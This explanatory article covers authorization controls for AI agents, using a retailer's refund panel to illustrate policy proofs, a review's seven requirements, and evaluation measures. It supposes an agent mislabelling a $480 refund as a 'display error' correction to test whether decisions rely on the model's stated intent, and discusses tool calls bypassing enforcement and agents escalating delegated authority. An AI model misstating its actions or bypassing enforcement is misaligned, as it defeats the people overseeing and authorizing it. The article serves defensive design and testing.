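### What a proof about the policy covers

Formal policy analysis examines the rules themselves, and for rules in a language such as Cedar, a solver can check a property for every possible request instead of a sample. The retailer might check whether any request above the viewer's own limit can succeed. Suppose a typo lets support staff refund up to $110 when their limit is $100. A tester who tried $60 and $140 would miss the error, but the solver could return a $105 refund as a counterexample.

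The proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, so a proof about amounts establishes nothing about regions. It also assumes that the facts in each request are correct. If the staff records wrongly place Priya in East, correct rules will let her refund East's orders.

Even a perfect policy has no effect on the night script, which never calls the policy. A policy proof should therefore be combined with a check that every route reaches the policy and with differential tests of the running system to catch wrong facts and faulty code.

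Formal methods can also cover some of the surrounding system. According to Surapani and colleagues, a program can check a simplified model of an agent's work to confirm that no tool call bypasses the enforcement point. A proof can also show that permissions never grow as one agent passes them to another, but it can't establish that a recorded grant matches what the person meant. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on what someone could infer by combining several permitted results the hardest to prove.

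### Seven requirements and the gaps in meeting them

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent authorization, which are useful for finding properties missing from a test plan. They rated how well ten families of mechanisms meet each requirement. The last column of this table gives the best rating any family received for each requirement.

| Requirement | What it means for the refund panel | Best rating |
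|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Each refund traces back through every program to a person | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | A record states what the panel may do for Priya | Substantial |
| Narrowing at each step | A helper agent never gets more authority than the panel | Complete, within the mechanism's own scope |
| Aggregation bounds | Limits cover the combined effect of many permitted steps | Partial |
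| Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task ends or somebody revokes it | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | Something other than the model can stop each call | Complete, within the mechanism's own scope |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can quietly change the record of who did what | Substantial |

The two "complete" ratings are narrower than they look. Capabilities received one because their holders can pass on less authority than they have, but never more. Sandboxing was given the other because it controls every effect on the host computer, but it can't determine whether Priya may refund an order.

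No family of mechanisms covers every requirement. Tokens that carry identity, narrowed permissions and a history from one agent to the next cover the most, with "substantial" ratings on five requirements. However, the evidence for them consists of design arguments and prototypes. Older mechanisms such as OAuth are in everyday use but cover less.

Besides aggregation bounds, the main gap is in work that crosses company boundaries, where each company can usually verify only its own part. The refund panel mostly avoids this because one retailer runs nearly all of it. For a simple system inside one organization, Surapani and colleagues would start with attributability, runtime enforcement and audit.

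The review covers 89 of about 180 works screened from academic databases and other sources. Two authors independently rated the 70 combinations of requirement and mechanism, disagreed on nine, and settled those by discussion. The authors call it a structured narrative review and don't claim that its coverage is systematic or its list of requirements complete. Many of the sources are preprints, and a rating of "none" means only that the authors found no suitable mechanism in those 89 works.

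The pre-deployment checklist requires answers backed by evidence, such as a log excerpt or a test result, not assurances. One question is whether any operation's authorization depends on the model stating its intent truthfully. The retailer could test this by having the agent label a $480 refund as "correction of a display error" and checking that the server's decision stays the same.

### What to measure besides blocked attacks

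A panel that refuses every request blocks every attack, so the retailer also has to measure *wrongful denials*. Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always omit them. The retailer could replay a month of legitimate refunds in a test copy, with each order and permission restored to its state at the time, and count the refusals. It should list refusals caused by the panel's $500 limit separately, since those are intentional. If a rule change blocks two more attacks but also stops 80 of 1,000 legitimate refunds, the retailer needs both figures to judge the change.

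The number of blocked attacks also does not measure how much harm the successful ones can do, so tests should record both how many attacks succeeded and the most serious action an attacker managed to take.

The retailer should measure delay from click to result and report the slowest 1 per cent as well as the median. It should repeat the measurement under heavy load. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker could use up the system's capacity to make decisions by sending requests that need slow, detailed checks.

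User burden includes the number of confirmations in a shift, the time they take and how many bad requests people approve anyway. It also includes administrators' work. If a small change to a refund rule takes a day to write and review, administrators may start granting broad exceptions to save time.

The last measure is whether a log can trace an action to a person. The retailer could choose 100 refunds at random from the card processor's statement and ask somebody who didn't build the panel to find who requested each one, through which app and under which rule. The sample should come from the statement because a refund that bypassed the service may have no log entry. Even if all 100 are traced correctly, up to about 3 per cent of all refunds could still be untraceable, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

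Many companies might do much worse. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which only 28 per cent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They caution that such surveys may reflect selection bias or commercial interests. The retailer would therefore learn more from its own 100 refunds.
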